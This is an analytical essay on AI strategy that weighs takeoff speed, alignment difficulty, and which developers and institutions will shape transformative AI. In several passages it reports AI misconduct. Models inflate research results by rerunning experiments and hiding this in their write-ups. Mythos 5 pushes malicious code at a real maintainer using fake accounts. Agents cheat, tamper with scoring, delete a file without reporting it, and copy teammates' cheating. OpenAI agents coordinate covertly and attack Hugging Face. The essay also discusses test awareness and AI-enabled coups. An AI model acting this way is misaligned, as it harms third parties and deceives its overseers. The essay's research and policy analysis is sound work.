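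The two views lead to different priorities even for people who agree on when AGI will arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society more resilient, so that it can absorb and repair harm as AI spreads. Christiano wants AI companies to stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Otherwise, he warns, China could steal a superintelligence during the takeoff, and the companies could no longer slow down even if they saw their models going wrong.

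### What tests of AI research show

If AI can't do AI research by itself, the feedback loop behind a fast takeoff can't fully start. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test by the research group Epoch AI. The researchers chose a training method that people had recently invented, in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. They then asked two models that had never seen the method, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, to invent something that worked as well. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access.

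Neither came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of that method's improvement, apparently by copying older techniques, and its version made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of training time and excluded gains that fell outside the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models exaggerated their success. They repeated nearly identical training runs so that chance would produce a better score, and their records show that they knew this would inflate the results. Sol left the reruns out of its write-up, and Fable 5 mentioned them only in passing. This is the sort of early alignment problem that Shlegeris expected industry to notice in a slow takeoff. It also slows automated research, because people have to check the work.

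Newer models probably knew the human method from their training data, but they couldn't match it. GPT-6 Astra did best by partly reconstructing the method, without mentioning where it came from. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to reproduce it and gave up after several failed experiments. AI therefore seems to have difficulty carrying out good ideas as well as having them. However, the test covers only one invention, and Owen and Bye say that recent models do far better than those of a year ago.

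Other tests of open-ended work support their result. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from Narayanan and Kapoor's newsletter, argues that most benchmarks cover narrow tasks whose results are easy to check. It concludes from two case studies that agents can't yet do research that is more open-ended.

Hong and colleagues tested the best models on Epoch AI's own work, including designing graphics and planning research projects, and judged the results by the standards they expect of people. The top scorers, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

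METR's November assessment of Anthropic seems to conflict with these results, since it found progress at about twice the historical rate. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out how much AI would have to help researchers to cause that. Progress comes from better algorithms and more computing power for training. To double the rate of overall progress through algorithms alone, algorithms would have to improve perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. She uses 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty.

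Better algorithms require both labour and experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter about equally, so that:

speed of algorithmic progress ∝ √(research labour × computing power for experiments)

With computing power fixed, doubling the speed takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she raises her estimate to about 10 times. That is close to the 12-fold gain that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls.

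The estimate depends heavily on the starting figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's result varies from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. Starting from 1.4, Cotra's steps give a labour gain of only about 3 before the final adjustment. The staff's estimates may also be too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers were producing eight times as much code in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain.

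AI could still be speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal while failing Epoch AI's test. AI can make a research team much faster if people supply a few important ideas and catch its mistakes, but the models in Epoch AI's test had to do everything themselves. If that help remains necessary, the acceleration could continue for a while without becoming an explosion.

### Forecasting takeoff may be harder than forecasting the date

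These tests mainly show how close AI is to taking over AI research. They show less about what would happen afterwards, when labour would be abundant and computing power scarce. Suppose a company had 1,000 times as much research labour but no additional chips. By Cotra's formula, its algorithms would at first improve 32 times as fast. If the rate of improvement were instead proportional to labour raised to the power of 0.1, they would improve only twice as fast. Alexander writes in Astral Codex Ten that he doesn't know how progress would work in these conditions, and doubts that anyone does.

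Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill of Epoch AI argue that the debate about an intelligence explosion rests on shakier data and assumptions than most people realise. They recommend experiments as the best way to improve the evidence. A good experiment on how far extra labour can replace computing power could be more useful than another forecast of when advanced AI will arrive, but only if it came early enough and its results held for systems more capable than those tested.

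Forecasters have already had trouble predicting the first stage of acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Lifland and colleagues were also surprised, and couldn't reach a firm conclusion about why their model was wrong. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

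Experts also disagree about the later stages. In a discussion hosted by Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Ege Erdil put the chance of a software-driven explosion in the next three years at 10–20%, while Kokotajlo put it above 50%. They agreed that either probability is high enough to require a serious plan, and that the United States should stop antagonising China if it may need a treaty. However, Erdil thinks it is too early to pause AI development. A better forecast would therefore help much more with deciding when to pause than with deciding whether to prepare.

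### A slow takeoff has its own dangers

Cotton-Barratt and Ord's advice to make takeoff slower assumes that people would use the extra time well, but they might use it badly. If AI becomes a little more capable each month and nothing terrible happens, warnings will start to sound alarmist. There may be no obvious moment to stop and check, as there would be before switching on a single machine that everyone knew was dangerous. By the time the danger was clear, hospitals, armies and power companies might depend on AI too heavily to switch it off.

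A slow takeoff also gives competitors time to catch up. Cotton-Barratt and Ord see some advantages in this, because no single system or company would control everything and one failure would be less likely to be fatal. But they don't claim that having many powerful developers is better overall. With more developers, more groups have to understand the safety measures and apply them properly.

Long-term plans that rely on laws or organisations designed for 2026 may also become outdated if AI causes mass unemployment or changes how governments work several years before superintelligence arrives. Someone who expects a slow takeoff therefore has reason to favour general knowledge and adaptable institutions over detailed rules for today's companies. Even if late arrival and slow takeoff tend to go together, they could not infer from the date how much the world will have changed by then.

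Mowshowitz rejects plans that need more time than a 2027 takeoff would allow and plans with no fallback if takeoff comes later, because small differences in how fast progress accelerates can produce very different dates.

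## Alignment difficulty as the more important variable

Most of the dangers of a fast takeoff come from AI that its makers can't control. If present methods can align even superintelligence, a fast takeoff would still be disruptive, but it would be much less likely to end in an AI takeover. If no method can, a slow takeoff only postpones the disaster. Two people can therefore agree on when AI will arrive and how fast it will improve, but disagree on whether anyone should build it.

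### Three levels of difficulty

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) divided the possibilities into three scenarios and described what the company would do in each.

In the optimistic scenario, the alignment methods that existed in 2023 are largely sufficient. These include training models on human ratings of their answers and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. More alignment research would mainly bring the benefits of AI sooner. The remaining dangers would be misuse, widespread automation and shifts in power between countries, so Anthropic might turn to helping policymakers address them.

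In the intermediate scenario, a catastrophe is plausible but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Technical research does the most good in this scenario. Towards the easier end, Anthropic expected to make a lot of progress by improving methods like Constitutional AI, while towards the harder end its best hope was interpretability research.

In the pessimistic scenario, nobody can control a system that is broadly more capable than people, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would then collect evidence that safety methods fail and try to persuade the world's institutions to prevent dangerous AI. If the problem were nearly but not completely unsolvable, Anthropic might instead support halting AI progress while research continued.

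An engineer skilled at improving training methods would do essential work in the intermediate scenario and less important work in the optimistic one. In the pessimistic scenario, the same work might do harm by giving companies confidence in systems they can't control. An engineer who came to believe the pessimistic scenario might therefore drop this work altogether, which is a bigger change of plan than most people would make on learning that AI will arrive in 2035 instead of 2030. Alignment difficulty was also the only variable that changed the choice in the earlier numerical example with two actions.

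Anthropic designed its research mainly for the intermediate scenario, where it expected to make the most difference, but it also said that people should act as though the pessimistic scenario might be real until they had enough evidence that it wasn't.

### What Anthropic has said since

*The Checklist*, a later plan by an Anthropic researcher, added a deadline. It divides the future into stages. AI speeds up safety research in the second stage, and researchers need to have solved the main safety problems by the third, when the best models are broadly superhuman. *The Checklist* warns that the second stage could end abruptly if AI research sets off an intelligence explosion. A problem of intermediate difficulty would then be as dangerous as an unsolvable one if it took too long to solve.

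Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three alignment failures in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company had turned off the safeguards that normally stop its models from helping with cyberattacks, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is telling Claude to attack anything. Still, these incidents count against the optimistic scenario, because an aligned model should stay within its instructions even without those safeguards.

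Others think developers can solve alignment by trial and error. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports one argument for this, that no new model will gain a decisive advantage over everyone else because models need a great deal of capital, they improve fairly slowly during training, and progress so far has been smooth. If that continues, developers can find the faults in one model and correct them in the next. This is partly an argument about takeoff speed, since a sudden jump in ability would leave no time to correct the faults.

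### The case for ignoring dates

In November 2025 a blogger argued that it doesn't matter whether superintelligence takes 5 years or 20 to arrive, only whether it arrives within the reader's lifetime. The blogger reasoned that nobody knows how to make something smarter than people without endangering everyone, and that people can start working on this problem today. If AI progress stalled for ten years and then resumed, the danger would be the same when superintelligence arrived.

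Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) take a similar view in *The Problem*, which they wrote as an introduction to the subject for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that opposes building superintelligence under present conditions. Two of them, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* the following month. Its title is also a prediction that depends on whether anyone builds superintelligence, not on when.

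Bensinger and colleagues would be uncomfortable ruling out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, and moderately surprised if it were still two decades away. They don't try to narrow this range. They expect human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's understanding and methods. They therefore want governments to prevent its development, at least until scientists agree that it can be done safely.

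Their warning assumes today's understanding and methods, so the date matters indirectly if researchers are likely to learn a lot in the meantime. For example, the warning might no longer apply if researchers understood AI much better by 2045.

Some readers thought *The Problem* also relied on a very fast takeoff. They argued that if roughly human-level AI existed for several years before superintelligence, people could study how it goes wrong and use it to do alignment research. One critic thought three years of this would make an AI takeover about a third as likely. A defender compared AI to a dragon growing up in a city. However slowly the dragon grows, it eventually becomes able to burn the city down, and what people learned from it when it was small has to work the first time once it is large. Both could be right, since practice on weaker AI may improve the odds of aligning superintelligence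 even if people only get one attempt.

### When extra years change the plan

Commenters on the November post objected that when superintelligence arrives determines which solutions are possible. If it is far enough away, for example, people might first use gene editing or brain implants to make some humans more intelligent, and leave alignment to them. The blogger accepted that timelines matter a lot for most technical work, and described the post's argument as a first approximation. It was meant for people who doubt any particular forecast but agree that superintelligence is likely to arrive within their lifetime.

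To see when the argument holds, suppose a group can either campaign to stop the development of superintelligence or do alignment research. The campaign has a 30% chance of success whatever the date. The research has a fixed chance of solving alignment each year.

| Chance of solving alignment each year | Solved within 5 years | Solved within 20 years | Better choice if AI is 5 years away | Better choice if AI is 20 years away |
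|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (very hard) | 2% | 10% | Campaign | Campaign |
| 4% (intermediate) | 18% | 56% | Campaign | Research |
| 15% (fairly easy) | 56% | 96% | Research | Research |

The blogger's conclusion is correct in the first row and in the last, where the group should do research in both cases. The date changes the choice only if the yearly chance of solving alignment is between about 2% and 7%. A forecast is therefore less useful to someone who is confident that alignment is very hard, or that it is easy, than to someone who thinks it is solvable but will take a couple of decades.

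Extra years can also help a political campaign. If a 20-year campaign had a 60% chance of success, campaigning would be the better choice in the middle row as well. Its chances depend on governments and companies, which the next section covers. Delay also has a downside. One commenter pointed out that more than a million people die every week, some of whom a safe superintelligence might have saved.

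### Which arrival date to plan for

The difficulty of alignment also affects which arrival dates people should prepare for. In the 2026 post *What timelines to act on*, Oscar Delaney complains that people have paid far more attention to which timelines are likely than to which ones they can do the most about.

Delaney describes a "firefighting" approach for people who think AI will probably go well. If they are right, most of the remaining danger comes from AI arriving unusually early, when nobody is ready, so people trying to prevent a catastrophe should concentrate on that case.

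People who think a catastrophe is very likely have reason to do the reverse, which Delaney calls "playing to your outs". In card games, an out is a card that would still let a losing player win. They expect that if humanity survives, AI will have arrived late and left time to prepare, so they should work on making the most of that time.

Delaney refers to a model in which success follows an S-shaped curve. Each unit of effort multiplies the odds of success by the same amount. Effort therefore achieves little when success or failure is nearly certain, and most when the chances are even. For a small amount of extra effort:

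value of effort ∝ P(date) × r × (1 − r)

P(date) is the chance that AI arrives at that date, and r is the risk of catastrophe if it does. Suppose there is a 30% chance of early arrival and a 70% chance of late arrival. The risks in this table are invented.

| | Someone who thinks the risk is low | Someone who thinks the risk is high |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if AI arrives early | 20% | 98% |
| Risk if AI arrives late | 2% | 80% |
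| Overall risk | 7% | 85% |
| Share of catastrophes that follow early arrival | 81% | 34% |
| Share of good outcomes that follow late arrival | 74% | 96% |
| Where extra effort does more good | Early arrival, by 3.5 times | Late arrival, by 19 times |

Both people have the same timeline but should prepare for different dates, and new forecasts would rarely change that. The first should prepare for early arrival unless its probability falls below 11%, and the second should prepare for late arrival unless the probability of early arrival rises above 89%. But someone who puts the risk at 70% if AI arrives early and 30% if it arrives late should prepare for whichever is more likely, and so has a practical reason to follow the forecasts closely.

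The model assumes that a unit of effort changes the odds equally at both dates, but Delaney lists several reasons why it might not. Effort could matter more if AI arrives early, because fewer people will be working on the problem and it will be easier to see what needs doing. On the other hand, many people in the field are junior and will have more influence later, and Delaney thinks AI regulation may have better prospects after the Trump administration.

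Delaney tentatively recommends planning for the 30th percentile of one's timeline, meaning the date by which one thinks there is a 30% chance that AI will have arrived. On Ord's forecast, that date is between 2031 and 2038. Delaney admits this is very simplistic. In theory, people should weigh the effects of their work across every possible arrival date, and in practice they should specialise in particular dates. Employees of leading AI companies should focus on very early arrival and high-school students on later dates, even if their forecasts are the same.

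### Can anyone learn the difficulty in advance?

Even if the difficulty of alignment affects plans more than the arrival date of advanced AI does, it is a poor subject for research if nobody can find out how hard alignment is before they have to act. The best recent evidence on whether people can find out in time comes from a test that went wrong.

In a July 2026 cybersecurity test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model also had access to the real internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created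 fake accounts to press the person in charge to accept it.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports the institute's investigation. Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated character, so the investigators tested whether it would stop if it had better information. During long tasks, the model works from a summary of what it has done so far. The investigators restarted the task in a simulation and added facts to this summary indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test.

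After about four such additions, Mythos 5 usually answered, when asked directly, that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But it still attacked in every sample, even after 16 additions. When the investigators also added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 samples. Someone who measured the model's alignment by asking it questions would have got the wrong answer.

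The researchers then ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios to see how often each would try to deliver malicious code to an outsider. They also examined the models' written reasoning to find out why the models held back when they did.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
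| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The Anthropic models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment. Mythos 5 raised that possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues say they can't confidently attribute the improvement to better alignment, because the newer models may have recognised the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the institute disagree about which explanation is right.

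OpenAI's models got worse over the same period, from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because the attack was impractical, so its 0% is less reassuring than it looks. Astra's 32% is also hard to interpret, because in 89% of runs its reasoning described its tool results as fabricated, and it might behave differently with a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such behaviour seriously anyway, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing them as simulated.

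Test awareness also appears outside cybersecurity. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests, another of the company's models privately considered whether it was being tested. The figure was higher in the scenarios most relevant to loss of control, such as those about resisting shutdown.

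It is hard to judge how difficult alignment is from a model's good behaviour, because an aligned model would behave well in a test and so would a misaligned model that recognised the test. If both are equally likely to pass, a pass is no evidence about which one the developer has. Anthropic similarly warned in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful AI exists. UK AISI considers it significantly harder, scientifically, to test whether a model will misbehave than to test what it can do.

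In work on "model organisms", which Transformer describes, researchers try to produce misalignment in real models under controlled conditions. They can then see how easily it appears and, because they know what they put in, which methods remove it. However, they can only create faults they have thought of, in models weaker than the ones they worry about.

Critics who want to move effort from timelines to alignment difficulty therefore face an objection they often raise themselves, that more study may not settle the question in time. In the earlier numerical example, research on difficulty lost most of its value when its accuracy fell from 90% to 75%, and a test that models can recognise may be less than 75% accurate.

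### Acting before the answer arrives

In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK institute, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50%. Irving uses this imprecise number to express that several fundamental debates about AI safety are unresolved. Irving expects them to remain so until it is too late to change course, and therefore wants to pause AI development now.

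If Irving is right, people will find out how hard alignment is too late to help them decide whether to pause, even though the difficulty determines whether pausing is correct. They will have to decide by comparing the two possible mistakes. An unnecessary pause delays the benefits of AI, while failing to pause when alignment is hard could kill everyone.

The comparison favours a pause only if people can use the time, and Irving seems to think they can. An earlier TIME profile reported that Irving considered alignment solvable but thought progress was too slow. In an interview written up by Tom Reed, Irving said that AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there is no compelling evidence they will keep working as systems go from human-level to superhuman. Irving would slow development now and fund a much wider range of theoretical and experimental research.

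The date therefore matters more to Irving than to the November blogger. Irving thinks superintelligence could arrive within two to three years, but allows that it might take 10 to 20 and hopes it will. Those extra years would provide much of the intended benefit of a pause. On this view, the important quantity is the difference between the time alignment needs and the time that remains, and a forecast of the arrival date is one of the two estimates needed to calculate it.

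### Do exact risk estimates matter any more than exact dates?

Many people summarise their view of AI risk as P(doom), the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. *Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* applies the critique of timelines to this number. It argues that a 1% risk is enough to make AI the most important existential risk, because the others seem less likely than that. It also argues that people should try as many promising safety projects as they can, and quickly, whether the true figure is 1% or 99%.

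The author also argues that people should care about how much they can reduce the risk, not how high it starts. This holds for the author's two examples, cutting the risk from 10% to 1% and from 99% to 90%, which are equally valuable because each adds nine percentage points to the chance of survival. But the author is wrong that both cuts multiply the expected value of the future by ten. Only the second does, by raising the chance of survival from 1% to 10%, while the first raises it from 90% to 99%.

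A commenter who works on setting priorities strongly disagreed, and would rather have reliable, widely trusted risk estimates than billions of dollars for reducing the risk. Such estimates help people decide how much to spend on AI compared with other causes. They can also determine whether an action is good or bad. For example, a government deciding whether to race for AGI has to compare the danger of an accident with the danger that a rival builds it first.

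For example, suppose racing doubles the chance of an accidental catastrophe, and losing to the rival would be as bad as adding 20 percentage points to that chance. If the risk without racing is 5%, racing adds 5 points but avoids a loss equivalent to 20, so the government should race. If the risk without racing is 40%, racing adds 40 points, so the government should not race. Knowing only that the risk is above 1% is therefore not enough to decide whether to race. The author replied that in a perfect world even a 1% chance of extinction would make everyone very cautious, but governments that fear a rival may not be.

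The government in this example only needs to know whether the risk is above 20%. *How should we think about the decision relevance of models estimating p(doom)?* asks whether a single threshold like this is usually enough, or whether people need to know the risk to the nearest order of magnitude. It cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who raised his estimate from about 5% to more than 10% but may not have changed any of his recommendations as a result. *Yudkowsky on “Don’t use p(doom)”* recommends giving a range, because most people can't justify a more exact figure.

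P(doom) also combines questions that call for different actions. Commenters on the first post distinguished the chance of surviving if nobody does anything from how much sustained effort could reduce the risk. One person might put the risk at 50% because they think alignment is nearly impossible but governments will probably stop development in time. Another might give the same number because they think alignment is manageable but companies may be careless. The first should support efforts to stop development, and the second should work on getting companies to use existing alignment methods.

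## Who builds the first systems, and the state of institutions

Critics of the focus on timelines also want to know who will build the first transformative AI and what condition institutions will be in at the time, because a careless company could cause a catastrophe even if good alignment methods exist, and determined governments might be able to prevent one without such methods.

### Four possible builders

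Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the risk of disaster from building AI depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see what it is doing, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He rejects the comparison to a dice roll with fixed odds. If he is right, what other people should do depends on which developer builds the first systems.

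If a cautious company that will delay a product to make it safe builds the first systems, its staff will probably use a good alignment method if someone gives them one. Outsiders can therefore help by inventing methods, joining the company or checking its work. Amodei thinks such a company can also improve its rivals. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then take much more interest in those practices. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

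In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) doubts that the public should rely on a company's caution. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race that Amodei wants to slow, and is preparing to sell shares to the public. Someone who shares this doubt should work on regulation even if the most careful company is ahead.

A careless company would not use a safety method that took a lot of time or money. Researchers who expect such a company to build the first systems should look for methods quick and inexpensive enough for a hurried team to adopt. Laws and lawsuits also matter more in this case, because they can force the company to do things it would not choose to.

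If a government project builds the first systems, customers and investors will have little influence over it. Courts, legislatures and the armed forces' own rules could still restrain it, so people who want to make it safer would need legal expertise or jobs in government.

If AI arrives later, a Chinese developer is more likely to be in the lead, and it would be largely beyond the reach of American law. Contacts with Chinese researchers and talks between governments would then be more useful than a bill in Congress. Another option is to try to keep China from taking the lead. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power, thanks partly to export controls, and should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. Amodei wants to keep those controls while seeking an agreement with China on safety.

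Some work is useful no matter who builds the first systems. Any of these builders could use a better test for deception, for example, so a researcher developing one doesn't need to predict who will be first. That prediction matters more to people choosing an employer, a government to advise or a law to support.

### How a lead becomes time for safety

A company that wants to stay ahead can stop improving its models and work on safety, but only until a developer that does not stop too catches up.

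Suppose company A is three months ahead of company B and eight months ahead of company C. A and B are both willing to slow down, but C isn't. A has three months for safety work if it doesn't trust B, but eight if the two agree to slow down together.

Amodei wants all the leading companies in democratic countries to make an agreement like this. The extra time would last until China's best developers caught up, and Brookings estimates that Chinese models are several months or more behind. But in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) hopes for an extra year or two. The companies probably couldn't get two years without losing their lead or widening it, unless China also slowed down.

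The value of this time depends on how much AI can help with safety research. In the earlier example of alignment at intermediate difficulty, researchers had a 4% chance of solving the problem each year, so six months would give them a 2% chance. If AI made them ten times as fast, those six months would equal five years of unaided work, and the chance would be 18%. A company therefore has reason to save its lead until AI can do much of the research, but if it waits too long, the AI doing the research may already be dangerous.

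A lead can also be shorter than it looks. A company that pauses for six months when its rival is only two months behind will spend the last four in second place. If a rival steals the leader's latest model, the lead may disappear at once.

The arrival date of transformative AI gives little information about who will build it or what state institutions will be in. If it arrives in 2029, the leading company could be a year ahead of its careless rivals or only a month, and the company would need very different safety plans in the two cases.

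### Who controls an aligned AI

If alignment succeeds, AI will do what its developers intend, but they may intend to seize power. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that AI more capable than humans would let a very small group, or even one person, take over a country. Today, anyone attempting a coup needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, who can refuse.

Forethought describes three ways in which AI could remove this obstacle. Political and military leaders could replace people with AI systems loyal only to them. The head of an AI project could give AI systems, for instance those in military robots, secret loyalties that are hard for inspectors to detect. A few people could have exclusive access to AI that surpasses top experts in weapons development, strategy and cyberattacks.

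Forethought thinks the people most likely to attempt such a coup are leaders of AI projects, heads of state and military officials. Company and government projects could therefore both be dangerous, even in an established democracy. The precautions also differ from ordinary alignment work. Inspectors would have to search AI systems for deliberately hidden loyalties, military AI would have to refuse illegal orders, and several independent bodies would need access to the most capable systems.

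A long lead gives a cautious builder time for safety work, but it is less attractive because it also gives the builder's leaders longer exclusive access to powerful AI. Merging America's AI companies into one government project might end the race between them and lengthen the lead over China, but it could also leave the president and a few officials in control of the only system of its kind. Someone who mainly fears misalignment might support the merger, while someone who mainly fears a coup might oppose it, even if they agree on when powerful AI will arrive.

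A coup could also make a takeover by misaligned AI easier. The plotters would have to give their AI systems weapons and authority, and could not rely on many people to supervise them.

### How much developers differ now

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker shows large differences between current models. One of its tests measures how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks, using 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeating each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system or crossing a boundary that the agent should respect. In one run, an agent told to free up storage space deleted a large file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

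The table gives results for eight of the 20 models.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

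OpenAI and Anthropic made the seven models that cheated least, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Models from the same company can also differ widely. Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated about eight times as often as Gemini 4 Neon. Gemini 4 Hydrogen cheated more than twice as often as Neon, although Gray Swan dates its reports on Hydrogen and Neon less than a week apart. Someone who knew that Google would build the first transformative AI would still know little about how often that AI would cheat.

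The figures also don't show how future systems will behave. Developers may train those systems differently and give them more dangerous tasks, and a more capable model may be better at recognising a test. Even current models rank differently on different tests. GPT-6 Astra is an earlier version of the model that did best on Gray Swan's test, but it did much worse than Claude Opus 5.5 in the UK AI Security Institute's simulations.

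An agent may also behave differently in a team than alone. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% cheated too. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% did. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

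A low rate of cheating for one agent therefore offers limited reassurance about a large team. If 256 agents each had an independent 0.8% chance of cheating, there would be an 87% chance that at least one would cheat. The others might then copy it.

A high rate of cheating is more informative. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports the view that a model that cheats when little is at stake may cause worse trouble when the stakes are higher. This fits an Anthropic study from August, described by InternetUA, in which models that learned to cheat during training later misbehaved more seriously. Releasing a model that cheats in half of its test runs also suggests that the company has low standards. Customers and regulators can press the company to improve now, before anyone knows whether or when it will build the first transformative AI.

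### Greenblatt's four plans

In October 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sorted strategies for dealing with misaligned AI by the political will they require, meaning how much companies and governments must be prepared to do and give up to reduce the danger. The last column of the table is an inference about what kind of work would be most useful in each case.

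| Plan | Political will | Time gained for safety | Useful work |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Countries make a strong, enforceable agreement to slow down | Perhaps 10 years | Ways to check that everyone is complying |
| B | The US government makes a longer American lead a top security priority | 1–3 years | Protecting models from theft and slowing rivals |
| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead on safety, with little government help | 2–9 months | Deciding how to use those months |
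| D | The leading company won't, but perhaps ten people inside it are trying to make its AI safer | Little or none | Safety measures that a few people can apply cheaply |

Greenblatt tentatively puts the risk of an AI takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A. Under the earlier assumptions of intermediate difficulty and research ten times as fast, researchers would have a 26% chance of solving alignment in nine months, the top of Plan C's range, and a 71% chance in three years, the top of Plan B's.

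The plans require different skills as well as different amounts of effort. Someone who spends five years designing inspections for an international agreement will achieve little if the world stays in Plan D. Under Plan A, a low-effort safety measure designed for ten overworked employees may be much less useful, because companies will have time for something better.

People can also try to move the world from one plan to another. On Greenblatt's figures, a campaign that makes Plan A one percentage point more likely, and Plan D one point less likely, cuts the overall risk by 0.38 points. If the world were otherwise certain to stay in Plan D, a technical project would have to lower the risk there from 45% to about 44.6% to do as much good. Both effects are too small to measure, so people have to choose partly by judging which kind of work they could do well.

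None of the four definitions includes an arrival date. Two people could both expect transformative AI in 2030 and still prepare for different plans because one trusts governments more than the other. Greenblatt also worked with Kokotajlo and others on a detailed proposal called Plan A, which Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* describes as their positive vision for AI.

### What moved institutions in 2026

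Forecasts might still matter if they are what persuades institutions to act. Events in 2026 provide some evidence on this.

In July, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that members of Congress demanded urgent action to find out what had happened and prevent it from happening again.

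Four later responses differ in how much they depend on forecasts.

| Response | What it is based on | Does it depend on a date? |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's call to "pace the frontier", September | Faster AI research and the Hugging Face attack | Partly, on a forecast for the next 6–12 months |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, September | What an AI system can do | Not for deciding what to ban |
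| California's suit against OpenAI, November | Harm that OpenAI allegedly should have foreseen | No |
| Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, November | Testing and reports of serious incidents | No |

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI has been improving much faster since about the summer, which he attributes mainly to AI increasingly helping to build its successors. The second is the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that a more capable group of agents, if equally misaligned, could cause a catastrophe. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the entire internet by secretly controlling huge numbers of computers. This forecast is about one danger rather than the arrival of transformative AI, but he would have less reason to slow down now if he thought that danger was ten years away.

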